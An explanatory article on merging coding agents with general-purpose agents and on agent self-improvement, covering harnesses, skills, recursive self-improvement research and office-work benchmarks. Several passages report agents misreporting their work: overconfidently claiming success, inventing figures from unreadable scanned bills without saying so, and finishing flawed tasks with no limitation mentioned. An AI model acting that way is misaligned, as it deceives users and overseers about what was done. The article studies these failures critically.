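# Merging Coding Agents with General-Purpose Agents, and Agents That Write Code to Extend Themselves

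## What coding agents and general-purpose agents are, and which parts of themselves they can change

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that it can act on a computer as well as answer questions. A coding agent reads a project's files, writes code, runs it, looks at the output and tries again. A general-purpose agent is meant for anything people do on a computer, such as writing documents, handling email, doing research and buying things. Companies first sold the two as separate products, but an agent that can write and run code can also do a lot of office work, and the products have been merging since about 2025.

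Apart from the model at its centre, an agent is made of code. A coding agent can therefore write new tools for itself, and in some research systems it rewrites the program it runs on. People usually call all of this "self-improvement", whether an assistant saves a useful script or an AI system designs its own successor. Evidence that an agent can do the first is only weak evidence that it can do the second. We can tell such cases apart by which part of the agent changes.

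### Model, harness and loop

A language model on its own takes in text or images and produces text. It cannot open a file, so the program around it does that. Engineers call this program the harness, and researchers often call it the scaffold. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the model and the harness together. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* treats a coding harness as a special case of a general harness, with extra components for managing and running code.

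*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, and it stops when the model returns a message with no tool call.

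The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to resend the history every time. The prompt therefore grows toward the limit of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. Once the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, does much the same, and instructions from early in a conversation can be lost in the process, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. A new session starts with an empty history, so anything an agent needs to know in a later session must be stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or somewhere outside the model where the harness can find it.

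One common place for changes is a skill, a folder of instructions and often scripts for a particular kind of job. In Claude Code, the context window starts with only a short description of each skill, and the harness loads the full text when a task needs it, so a large collection takes up little space.

Two other parts limit and check what the agent does. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks the agent's code can reach. It may cover less than a user expects. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox covers commands run through the built-in command-line tool, but tools that the user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits. A verifier is a program or test that decides whether the agent did the task correctly. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, reserve the word for checks that come with some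 guarantee, such as a proof checker, and call a language model that grades another model's work a "judge". Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025) recommends explicit rules as the best form of feedback and describes grading by a second model as generally not very robust.

### A folder of receipts

Suppose somebody comes back from a work trip with a folder of 60 receipts, 41 PDFs and 19 photographs, and wants an expense sheet listing the date, shop, currency and amount for each.

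With a chat assistant that has no tools, the user uploads the receipts, probably in batches, and the model writes out a table. The user pastes it into a spreadsheet, notices that two receipts are missing and asks again. The model generates the total at the bottom as text, like the rest of the table, without running a program to add it up. Few chat products still lack tools. Anthropic explained in 2025 that when someone asks its chat app for a spreadsheet, the model writes a Python script that creates the file. The user is therefore already working with something close to a coding agent, without seeing it.

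A screen-clicking agent receives a picture of the screen and responds with an action, such as clicking a point or typing text. The harness performs the action and sends a new picture. The agent opens the first receipt in a viewer, reads it, switches to the spreadsheet, clicks on a cell, types the date, moves one cell to the right, and continues this way through all 60 receipts. This takes several hundred actions, and one misplaced click can put an amount in the wrong row. But it works with any program that has a window, including a company's old expense portal that can't be accessed any other way.

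A coding agent starts by listing the folder, then writes and runs a short script to extract the text from the PDF files. Seven yield no text because they are scans, so the agent has the model read them as images, along with the photographs. A second script collects everything into a spreadsheet with formulas for the totals. The agent then checks that the 60 files have produced 60 rows and that every date falls within the week of the trip. If there are only 59 rows, it looks for the missing one and runs the script again. It would need to write hardly any more code for 600 PDF files than for 41. These checks would miss a misread amount, such as 18.40 in a photograph entered as 13.40, which the agent could catch only by comparing the row with the photograph or a bank statement.

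When the job is done, some scripts are left over. What happens to them next is where the question of self-improvement begins.

### Five things an agent might change

The table continues the receipts example. A "yes" to the question in the last column puts a change in that row.

| What changes | In the receipts example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A throwaway script | The script that reads the PDF files, which nobody keeps | Would a new session tomorrow start without it? |
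| A saved tool, skill or memory | The same script in a skill folder, with a note on when to use it | Does an unchanged harness make it available to an unchanged model in later sessions? |
| The harness code | A loop that now sends every photograph to the model twice and compares the readings | Is the program that runs the model different, while later edits still come about in the old way? |
| The procedure that makes improvements | A new rule that keeps a harness edit only if it does better on 200 old receipts | Does the system now propose, test or select its next changes differently? |
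| The weights of a successor model | A new model that has learned from records of past expense sheets | With the old harness and the same prompt, does the model still behave differently? |

Surveys divide some of these categories differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, which includes prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The state of the current task, $X_t$, is separate and normally disappears when the task ends. The throwaway script belongs to $X_t$. A saved skill and an edited loop both belong to $\Sigma_t$, so the paper's term "scaffolding improvement" covers two rows of the table. Keeping those rows separate is useful in practice because a user can open a saved note, read it and delete it,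 whereas an edit to the loop affects every later task, and a bad edit can break the program that would have to repair it.

Some skills can also modify the agent itself. Ren and colleagues distinguish a skill that acts on the task, such as a routine for reading receipts, from one that acts on the agent, such as a routine for patching its own harness. Saving the patching routine is self-extension, meaning that the agent adds something it can use later without changing its harness or model, but running the routine is self-modification because it changes the harness code.

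The improvement procedure is the hardest row to picture, since in everyday software it is just the developers. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call it the improver and give it four jobs: to propose changes, evaluate them, select among them and apply them. They write one step of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}),$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is version $k$ of whatever is changing (in this formula $X$ can be any part of the agent), $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver. The small $k$ on the improver is the thing to watch. An agent can get better for a hundred rounds while $\mathcal{I}$ stays exactly the script that the researchers wrote on the first day.

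Changing the weights does not necessarily change the improver either, since a company can train one new model after another by the same method. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper about robots, makes the general point that weights, memory and code do not correspond to fixed levels of evidence, so the order of the table is not a ranking. Systems in the last row also differ in how much of the weight change the agent makes itself. In most systems where an agent helps with training, the agent picks the data or the settings, and a standard optimiser then computes the new weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes an exception called SELFWRITE, in which the model writes a program that edits its weights directly, and the edited model then writes the next edit. An edit is kept only if it passes a fixed outside check on problems that the editing model never sees.

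### What deserves the name

The term "self-improvement" is used loosely. Chen and colleagues define it as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or of its own outputs, so a coding agent that fixes a bug in its receipt script has improved itself. Liu and colleagues count a revised piece of work, even one the user keeps, as lasting improvement of the agent only if something reusable also changes. This narrower definition is more useful here, because the broader one would include any agent that has rerun a failed command.

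Both groups agree that calling a change "better" requires some kind of evaluation. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition, and they find that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the checks are stronger. A change therefore counts as self-improvement if the agent made it, it lasts beyond the task, and there is some reason beyond the agent's own opinion to think that later work goes better. Many everyday cases meet only some of these conditions.

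Take an agent that saves a note about a user's preferences. Claude Code does this automatically, and at the start of each session the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes, whichever comes first, according to Anthropic. If the note records that this user wants all amounts in euros, tomorrow's expense sheet will come out differently. The change lasts and the agent made it, so it is self-extension. Whether it is an improvement depends on whether the note is right, and usually no verifier has looked. "Personalisation" seems a fairer word, at least until someone measures the effect. (Claude Code also loads a file of standing instructions that the user writes. The same sentence about euros in that file would do the same work, but the user would have done the improving.)

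When an agent installs a package, whether the change lasts depends on the machine. Say a coding agent downloads a library for reading scanned text. If it works in a sandbox that is deleted afterwards, the library is deleted too. On the user's own laptop, the library stays and becomes part of what Liu and colleagues call the environment, the setting in which the agent works, though a later session may or may not find it. If the agent also saves a line saying that the library exists and how to call it, later sessions can rely on it, and the library and the note together make a small self-extension. Ren and colleagues go a bit further and count a reusable installer as a skill in itself, whose whole value is the lasting change it makes.

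An agent can rebuild its own harness without improving anything. In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, Monperrus had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent, and Claude Code built an agent from it. That agent then built a second working agent from the same specification. Every line of the second agent's harness was therefore written by an agent of the same design, much as a compiler can compile itself. But the second agent only had to meet the same specification as the first, and nobody measured any improvement.

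The case that gets the most attention is a company whose engineers use an agent to write the agent's next version. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said the model had helped to engineer itself, a claim that the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) promptly discussed. Both the harness and the weights change in such a company. But people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge the results and decide what to scale or deploy, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), so this is AI-assisted development rather than an agent improving itself.

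The "self" could also be something larger than one agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word for a loop that runs through the whole field, in which AI speeds up AI research and the research yields better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of agents, people, automated tests and data centres, without any single program rewriting itself. On that reading the company does belong in the discussion, but it isn't enough to show that AI writes a growing share of the code. The improvements from one round must also add to the capacity for the next. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, made the same distinction in September 2026 about a model that writes a useful training script. The model has contributed to AI development, but it takes a further argument to show that the next round goes better as a result, and another to show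 that this could continue without people in charge.

Definitions of recursive self-improvement in public debate fall all along this range, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has begun. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about the field, describes it as AI systems helping to train their successors, which already happens. Anthropic uses the term to mean an AI system designing and developing its successor fully autonomously, which it says has not happened yet.

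### Whether a system with a frozen model can count

A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same while the agent around it changes. Researchers have argued over whether such a system can improve itself recursively at least since Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built one and then declined the title. STOP begins with a short program, the seed improver. It asks a language model (GPT-4, in the main experiments) for several better versions of some other program and returns whichever scores highest. The next step is to hand the improver its own source code as the program to improve. An improver's score at this step, the "meta-utility" $\hat{u}$, is the average result it achieves on a set of ordinary tasks. In symbols,

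$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L),$$

so improver number $t$ is what improver $t-1$ produces when it works on itself with the help of the language model $L$. The formula has no step that changes $L$, and for this reason Zelikman and colleagues called their work "not full recursive self-improvement". They were measuring it against the older ideal of I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps.

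Later authors have mostly used the term less strictly. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) observes that in work on software agents it now refers to loops that improve something outside a frozen model. *Dalek* (2026) traces how the target of improvement moved from prompts to workflows, then to harness code and finally to the optimiser's code. In July 2026 the newsletter Latent Space reported that many readers took a post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng as reframing recursive self-improvement around the harness.

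There is an argument behind the looser usage as well as habit. A frozen model does not mean a fixed set of things the agent can do. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) models the system as a pair, the weights $W$ and the changeable code $C$, and supposes that the range of changes the system can come up with depends on $C$. Rewriting $C$ can then widen that range without touching a weight, and progress can come in jumps. STOP itself offers some support. An improver that had evolved on one puzzle scored 75.1% on random 3-SAT problems, a standard test in logic, where the seed improver scored 21.2% with the same GPT-4 behind it. (On a version of the quadratic assignment problem, the gain was only 1.5 points.)

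The case for strictness rests on a ceiling that *Audit the Scaffold* itself assumes: for any given weights, there is a best quality that no scaffold the model can build will exceed. Both this ceiling and the widening range are assumptions of a mathematical model, not measurements. But STOP's results also suggest that the weights matter. The same self-improvement loop raised average performance over the first rounds with GPT-4 and lowered it with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, so the direction depended on the frozen model.

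Whether a system changes its weights may be the wrong test for recursive self-improvement. Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 classification, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts, defines weak recursive self-improvement as better performance within a fixed framework, and strong recursive self-improvement as an improvement in the ability to improve. By that standard, STOP is at least the right kind of system to count as strong, because its improver works on itself, while a company that trains new weights by an unchanged method is not. The 2023 disclaimer that STOP is not "full" recursive self-improvement seems right, though it slightly understates how recursive STOP is.

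Zelikman and colleagues warn that an improver that does better on ordinary tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself, and that a score that rises from round to round may only reflect more attempts. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), also about robots, proposes a stricter comparison. The updated improver revises itself twice on equal budgets, once with everything it has learned from earlier repairs and once without that knowledge. Both revisions are then tested on failures the improver has never seen. The revision made with the knowledge should outperform both the other revision and the improver that produced it. As of July 2026, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* found no deployed system that had convincingly reached the strong level.

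## Why a coding agent can do work other than programming

The agent with the folder of receipts did an office job by writing two short scripts. The argument that coding agents can do most other office jobs the same way depends on four claims: most office work is done through software; code can carry out almost any operation on software, and can combine operations; language models are unusually good at code because tests give them clear feedback during training; and that ability carries over to other work. The last claim has the least evidence.

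### How much work passes through software

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) claims that knowledge work takes place entirely in software, meaning business applications, browsers, spreadsheets and databases. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) helps to show how much work that covers. Wang and colleagues started from O*NET, a US government database that lists 18,796 task requirements for 923 occupations, and kept the tasks that people do on a computer and that a digital agent might help with. That left 2,131 tasks (about 11%) in 287 occupations (about 31%). The 11% counts each listed task once, however many people do it and for however long. So the claim covers office work and leaves out most of what nurses or roofers do. Within the 287 occupations, five skills that Wang and colleagues considered feasible to automate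 (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) account for 71.9% of daily work activities.

Even when office work is done in software, the information an agent needs can be hard to find. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested agents in a simulated company that was created before the tasks were set. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when given material that experts had prepared for each task, but 68.0% when given everything that an employee in that role could see. Some of what a job depends on, such as a discount agreed over the phone, may not be in any file.

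### What code adds to a list of tools

Developers used to give most agents a fixed list of tools, which the model usually called by writing JSON, a text format for structured data. A banking agent might have one tool for reading a balance and another for transferring money. Such an agent can do only what its tools allow, and normally takes one step at a time. An agent that writes code can install a library that its developers never thought of, store a result in a variable, and apply the same steps to a thousand files in a loop.

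In January 2024 the survey *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* argued that code suits agents because people can read it, machines can execute it, and it expresses detailed commands more exactly than ordinary language. A month later, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeAct, a system in which every action is a piece of Python, in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. They compared Python with JSON and a fixed text format, using 17 models and 82 tasks that typically need several tools, such as planning a trip. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With Python, it also needed about two fewer turns per task. The often-repeated figure of "up to 20%" higher success comes from this comparison and refers to percentage points.

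They also tested tasks that need only a single tool call, where there is nothing to combine. On these, the same GPT-4 model scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with Python. Python's advantage on the longer tasks therefore probably came from loops and variables, not from being an easier format for the model. Weak models gained little from Python, and the best open model did worse with it, solving 13.4% of the longer tasks compared with 15.9% with JSON.

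All those models are now obsolete, but a similar pattern shows up on phones. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared three agents that typed commands with three that tapped the screen, and every command-line agent beat every screen agent. That result means little by itself, because the 45 tasks came from a set designed to favour the command line, and even the best agent solved only 68.9% of them. The size of the gap on different kinds of task is more interesting. It was widest, at roughly 52 points, when agents had to add up or rank many items, and next widest, at roughly 41, when they had to filter items by several conditions. A database query does either in one step, while a touchscreen shows only a few items at a time.

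Code alone is not always the best tool set, though. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li et al., 2025) starts from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent with a command line, Python, a file editor and a text-only browser. It adds screenshots to the browser, a web search service and a viewer for files such as PDFs and slides. The resulting agent, OpenHands-Versa, ran unchanged on three benchmarks and beat the best earlier results that others could reproduce on each. It led by 9.1 points on SWE-Bench Multimodal (bugs in software with a visual side), 1.3 on GAIA (research questions that need the web and various files) and 9.1 on The Agent Company (simulated jobs at a software firm).

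Those margins overstate what the tools contributed. OpenHands-Versa ran on a newer model than the specialised agent it beat on SWE-Bench Multimodal, and the earlier record on The Agent Company belonged to an older version of OpenHands, itself a coding agent. Soni and colleagues also ran a more reliable comparison, with OpenHands and OpenHands-Versa both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The extra tools added 13.9 points on GAIA and 4.6 on The Agent Company, and lowered the score on SWE-Bench Multimodal by 0.4. So a coding agent could already do some general work, and the few extra tools helped most on tasks that required looking things up. Even the choice of search provider changed the GAIA score by about 7 points.

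By late 2026 the case for code faced a different objection, that agents can do a lot of office work without it. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Three models scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. When the models had no browser and could run code on the files instead, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. The larger difference was in cost. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code, and on a set of longer banking tasks, code cut costs by 80 to 90% for the two models reported. For standard office files, the main advantage of code is now its lower cost.

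### Tests as a training signal

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Scoring code takes little human effort because a computer can run the tests.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe one such scheme in detail. They work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, and used 1,700 of its tasks to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a model whose weights anyone can download. In 1,000 of the tasks the model had to change an existing program. Hidden tests checked the requested change, and other tests checked that everything else still worked. The reward for an attempt was

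$$R = g \times \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_n}{n},$$

where $F_1$ to $F_n$ are the results on the $n$ new requirements, each between 0 and 1, and $g$ is 1 if every old feature still works and 0 if any of them has broken. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 new requirements and breaks nothing earns 0.25. One that meets all 12 but breaks a single old feature earns nothing.

The model gets partial credit because it learns from differences between its attempts at the same task. Say it solves a task one time in ten and makes eight attempts. With plain pass or fail marks, all eight would get the same mark 43% of the time, and the model would learn nothing. Partial credit gives a near miss a higher mark than a hopeless attempt, even though both fail.

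After this training, the model's score rose from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses problems from real software projects. On SWE-Marathon, where a single project can take hours, the model completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1. These figures come from a single training run, but the model improved on all six benchmarks tested.

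Tests clearly work as a training signal, but they may not be the main reason models are good at code. Models' initial training also includes a huge amount of code, and the CodeAct paper gives the resulting familiarity as one reason Python suits them. Other kinds of work can also be checked automatically. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) generates business tasks from a formal description of the work, and the same description produces the program that grades them. Making 300 tasks this way took about 40 hours of experts' time, whereas *Anchor* reports that The Agent Company took roughly 3,000 hours for 175. *Anchor* also points out that tests for code can be poor: when researchers strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, an older bug-fixing benchmark, 24.4% of the leaderboard rankings changed. Code has a head start because developers had already written many tests for their own use, and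 other kinds of work could catch up wherever someone can define a correct result.

### Whether skill at code carries over

The most direct test would be to train a model only on code and then test it on office work. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen tested their model only on more coding. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a model in stages, comes slightly closer. After a stage of about 4,000 terminal and software tasks, the model's score fell by only 0.48 points for following instructions and 0.20 points for competition mathematics. That counts against the idea that coding practice improves every skill, but the two scores were already around 96% and 88%, and neither test resembles a long job with files and tools.

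The clearest evidence of transfer is in the opposite direction, from office work to programming. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5 on 363 office tasks, such as reviewing a company's software subscriptions, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. They attribute the gain to habits that long jobs of any kind exercise, such as remembering the overall goal during a detour and checking that a step really worked. The records of the coding runs are consistent with this explanation. After training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

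*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same training and a limitation of the evidence. Before the reinforcement learning, the model had learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages, so some of the improvement at coding may have come from imitating how Kimi works. There was also only one full training run.

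Two older results do show training on code improving performance on other tasks. The CodeAct team trained small models on 7,000 interactions with code actions, mixed with ordinary conversations, and the models also improved at agent tasks in which they acted through text. Ivanov and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding code to a model's initial training data raised its scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% in relative terms. Neither result provides much evidence on whether a model that can fix a bug can also do work such as running a purchasing department.

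A coding agent's programming skill may not need to carry over to other kinds of work, at least for the parts of a job that somebody can turn into a script, because the agent uses that skill directly to write the script. But programming practice might not teach the agent what the script should do.

### A coding agent in a business system

Ivanov and colleagues tested this in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software a company uses to manage its orders, stock, purchases, staff records and accounts. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a widely used ERP system, and gave an agent a command line as its only tool. The agent had a database login, a folder for temporary files and basic examples of five kinds of Odoo record. It didn't have full documentation, so it had to work out the rest by querying the system. The agent ran on two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

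In one task, a customer wants 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another customer wants 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent has to decide which chairs to take from stock, which to have made and which parts to buy, then enter all the orders in Odoo. It must keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimise procurement costs and leave list prices unchanged. A verifier then compares the database with a description of the correct result to check whether the agent met the constraints, found the best plan, linked the records properly (for instance, each purchase to the sale it served) and followed the written policy.

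On ten easy scenarios, such as choosing the cheapest vendor or issuing an invoice, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%, a strong result given that nobody had built it any tools for Odoo. The researchers then tested both Claude and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of rising difficulty, the harder of which required five or more decisions under five or more constraints. At medium difficulty, the agent's plans worked but cost more than necessary. On harder scenarios, it began to violate constraints and kept worse records of its decisions. GPT-5's plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo and scored lower throughout. The researchers note that many of the hard scenarios would have been difficult for a person without a computer, but the agent had one and could have written a program to search for the cheapest plan.

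Some of the failures were planning errors. The rest fell into four types, which Ivanov and colleagues call lazy heuristics, hallucinations, ignored constraints and overconfidence.

The lazy heuristic came up in a task whose policy was to order only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country in its own field, but the agent's script ignored that field and counted a vendor as American if its name contained "American", "Northern", "Catalyst" or one of several other words. Suppose the list includes American Lumber in Toronto, Northern Foam in Minnesota and Hansen Plywood in Ohio. The script accepts American Lumber, which breaks the policy, and Northern Foam, which is correct by luck. It rejects Hansen Plywood, which may be the cheapest supplier that the policy allows. If the agent then orders from American Lumber, Odoo accepts the order because orders to Toronto vendors are valid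 in Odoo.

If the agent had used the country field but misspelled its name, the script would have crashed with an error message, and the agent would probably have fixed the spelling on its next turn. The researchers' main explanation for what went wrong is that a coding agent gets immediate, precise feedback about its code, while mistakes about the business mostly produce no message. Odoo blocks obviously invalid entries, but it can't detect that an order breaks a policy written in the agent's instructions.

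In the hallucination case, by contrast, the code was sound but the agent's belief was false. The agent had to scrap some circuit boards with condensation damage. It decided that damp boards must have been in a fridge, searched Odoo for a storage location called "fridge", found none and concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away. They were in the warehouse with all the others. The agent did have a hint that it was wrong, the empty search result, but explained it away.

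In the other cases, the agent didn't follow a rule. One policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled them separately. In purchasing tasks, it looked up margins and delivery times correctly but didn't apply them.

The agent was also overconfident, almost always reporting success whether its solution was the best one, a poor one or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training on code encourages this, since a model rewarded when scripts run and tests pass may learn to treat any run without errors as a success. The idea is plausible but untested, because they did not compare their agents with models that had less training on code. Asking the agent to write its own tests might not have solved the vendor problem either, because a test that looked for "American" in the vendor's name would have passed.

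### What newer models have changed

The closest follow-up is *Anchor*, which two of the same researchers published in May 2026. They used their task generator to produce 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, then ran newer models on them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents followed all the rules in 25.9% of trials and found the best possible plan in 17.4%. These averages include weak models and agents that worked through the graphical interface, so a good coding agent will have done better. But Rana and Ivanov found that as tasks got harder, the agents violated explicit constraints rather than just making somewhat worse trade-offs.

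Models have improved a lot since then, and the 98% on short tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint is one sign of it. They score lower on longer work. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on banking, law and consulting tasks that take a professional several hours. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of their research institute, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. When a colleague had tried earlier to hand parts of his job to AI, it failed at every task.

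ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, comes closest to the conditions that defeated the 2025 agents, because the agent has to keep to an organisation's rules while its responsibilities change. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). So this is something the very best models can now often do, and most others can't. (A much lower figure, 12% for the best model, comes from Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*. Their benchmark covers specialist fields like chip design and quantitative trading, and they built it to be hard for frontier models, so it isn't much of a guide to ordinary office work.)

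Agents still score lower on tasks with rules, though these tasks may also be harder in other ways. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on software for managing customer records. They fully succeeded in 82.1% of trials on tasks without prohibitions and 66.8% on tasks with explicit policy constraints. On the constrained tasks, they passed the checks for forbidden actions 91.2% of the time, so in most of the failed trials the agent did nothing forbidden but got some other part of the job wrong. This looks different from 2025, when agents ignored rules outright.

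Agents still make silent errors. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested two coding agents on a standard office software exam in mid-2026. Their code ran successfully 98 to 99% of the time, but the better agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored only 68.8%, against a reference score of 95.5%. It lost marks on details such as exact style names, colours and chart layouts, none of which would make a script crash. In December, Artificial Analysis examined 400 attempts in which an agent finished an office task but lost points. In 349 of them, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation. Those agents worked through the browser, and their usual mistake was misreading the screen, so the problem is not limited to code.

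### Where code is a poor medium

#### Programs that code can't get into

A script can operate a program only if the program accepts commands or stores its data in files that the script can edit. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could use only the screen with agents that could use only commands, on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. The commands came from a project called CLI-Anything, which had written a set for each application. The best screen agent passed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best command-line agent passed 48.2%.

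The shortfall came mostly from missing commands. The original set could satisfy only 37.6% of the verifier's checks. When the researchers added the missing commands, the command-line agent's score rose to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper limit because they used the verifier to choose the additions. However, they did not let the agents write free-form code or edit files directly, as a real coding agent would.

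Whether a job looks visual is a poor guide to whether a command-line agent or a screen agent will do it better. The best command-line agent beat the best screen agent at visual design, by 54.9% to 47.1%, partly because a diagram file is a list of shapes, labels and connectors. But in RenderDoc, a tool for examining how a computer draws 3D graphics, the command-line agent passed 9.8% of the tasks and the screen agent passed 51.2%.

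Coding agents can also be faster than screen agents. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared them on 343 tasks suitable for both. The screen agents passed more tasks, but they took 288 and 622 seconds on average, while Claude Code took 141. Screen agents have since become faster, although OpenAI still reports about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a difficult test of computer use, where it scored 72.6%.

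The practical solution is to give an agent both a command line and control of the screen. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a screen agent solved 41 more of 244 tasks when it also had a command line. The agent in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) can click and type, but it still used the command line in 92.0% of the tasks on one desktop benchmark. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025. Their agents could use a mouse but worked through code 93.8% of the time, even on design tasks.

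#### Rules that nobody has written down

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. To qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, an owner must have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told her that both dates met this requirement, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, a deadline she could miss if the sale is delayed. The agent had evidently applied the public tax rule, but it didn't follow the unwritten practice of good advisers, who warn clients about deadlines they haven't asked about.

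People meet unstated expectations without thinking of them as rules. When Wang and colleagues asked for a company web page, two of the three human workers made one that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent made one for laptops only. An employer can write an expectation like this into the agent's instructions, but usually only after noticing that the agent didn't meet it.

#### Work that nobody can check automatically

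The method in *Anchor* suits decisions with a measurable goal, such as which unpaid invoices to chase first. The quality of a logo or a strategy memo can't be calculated this way. Hong and colleagues judged the work at their institute by the standards they apply to their own staff, which they say took more effort than most benchmarks do. That effort makes it laborious to train agents on this kind of work as well as to test them. The agent also has no reliable sign that it should keep going.

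Often a check exists but misses important errors. One of the 2025 agents in Wang and colleagues' study had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the scans, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered the file without saying so. Counting the rows would not catch invented or misread amounts.

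## How the coding and general products are being merged

A company that already sells a coding agent can adapt it for office work by giving it an easier-to-use interface, so it has little reason to build a second agent from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic both took this approach in 2026. News reports call it merging, but the word can mean three different things.

Two products can share an engine, where the same harness runs both but the user still sees two separate programs. Someone with a folder of 60 receipts to process would notice no difference. The products can also share an app, with one window and perhaps one memory, one set of files and one list of past conversations, though the user still has to know which tab handles receipts. Or they can share a conversation, where the user types a request about the receipts without picking a mode.

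By early December 2026, both companies were running their office products on their coding agents' engines and had begun to let people chat and hand over office work in the same conversation. Both still kept their coding products separate.

### OpenAI: from Codex into ChatGPT

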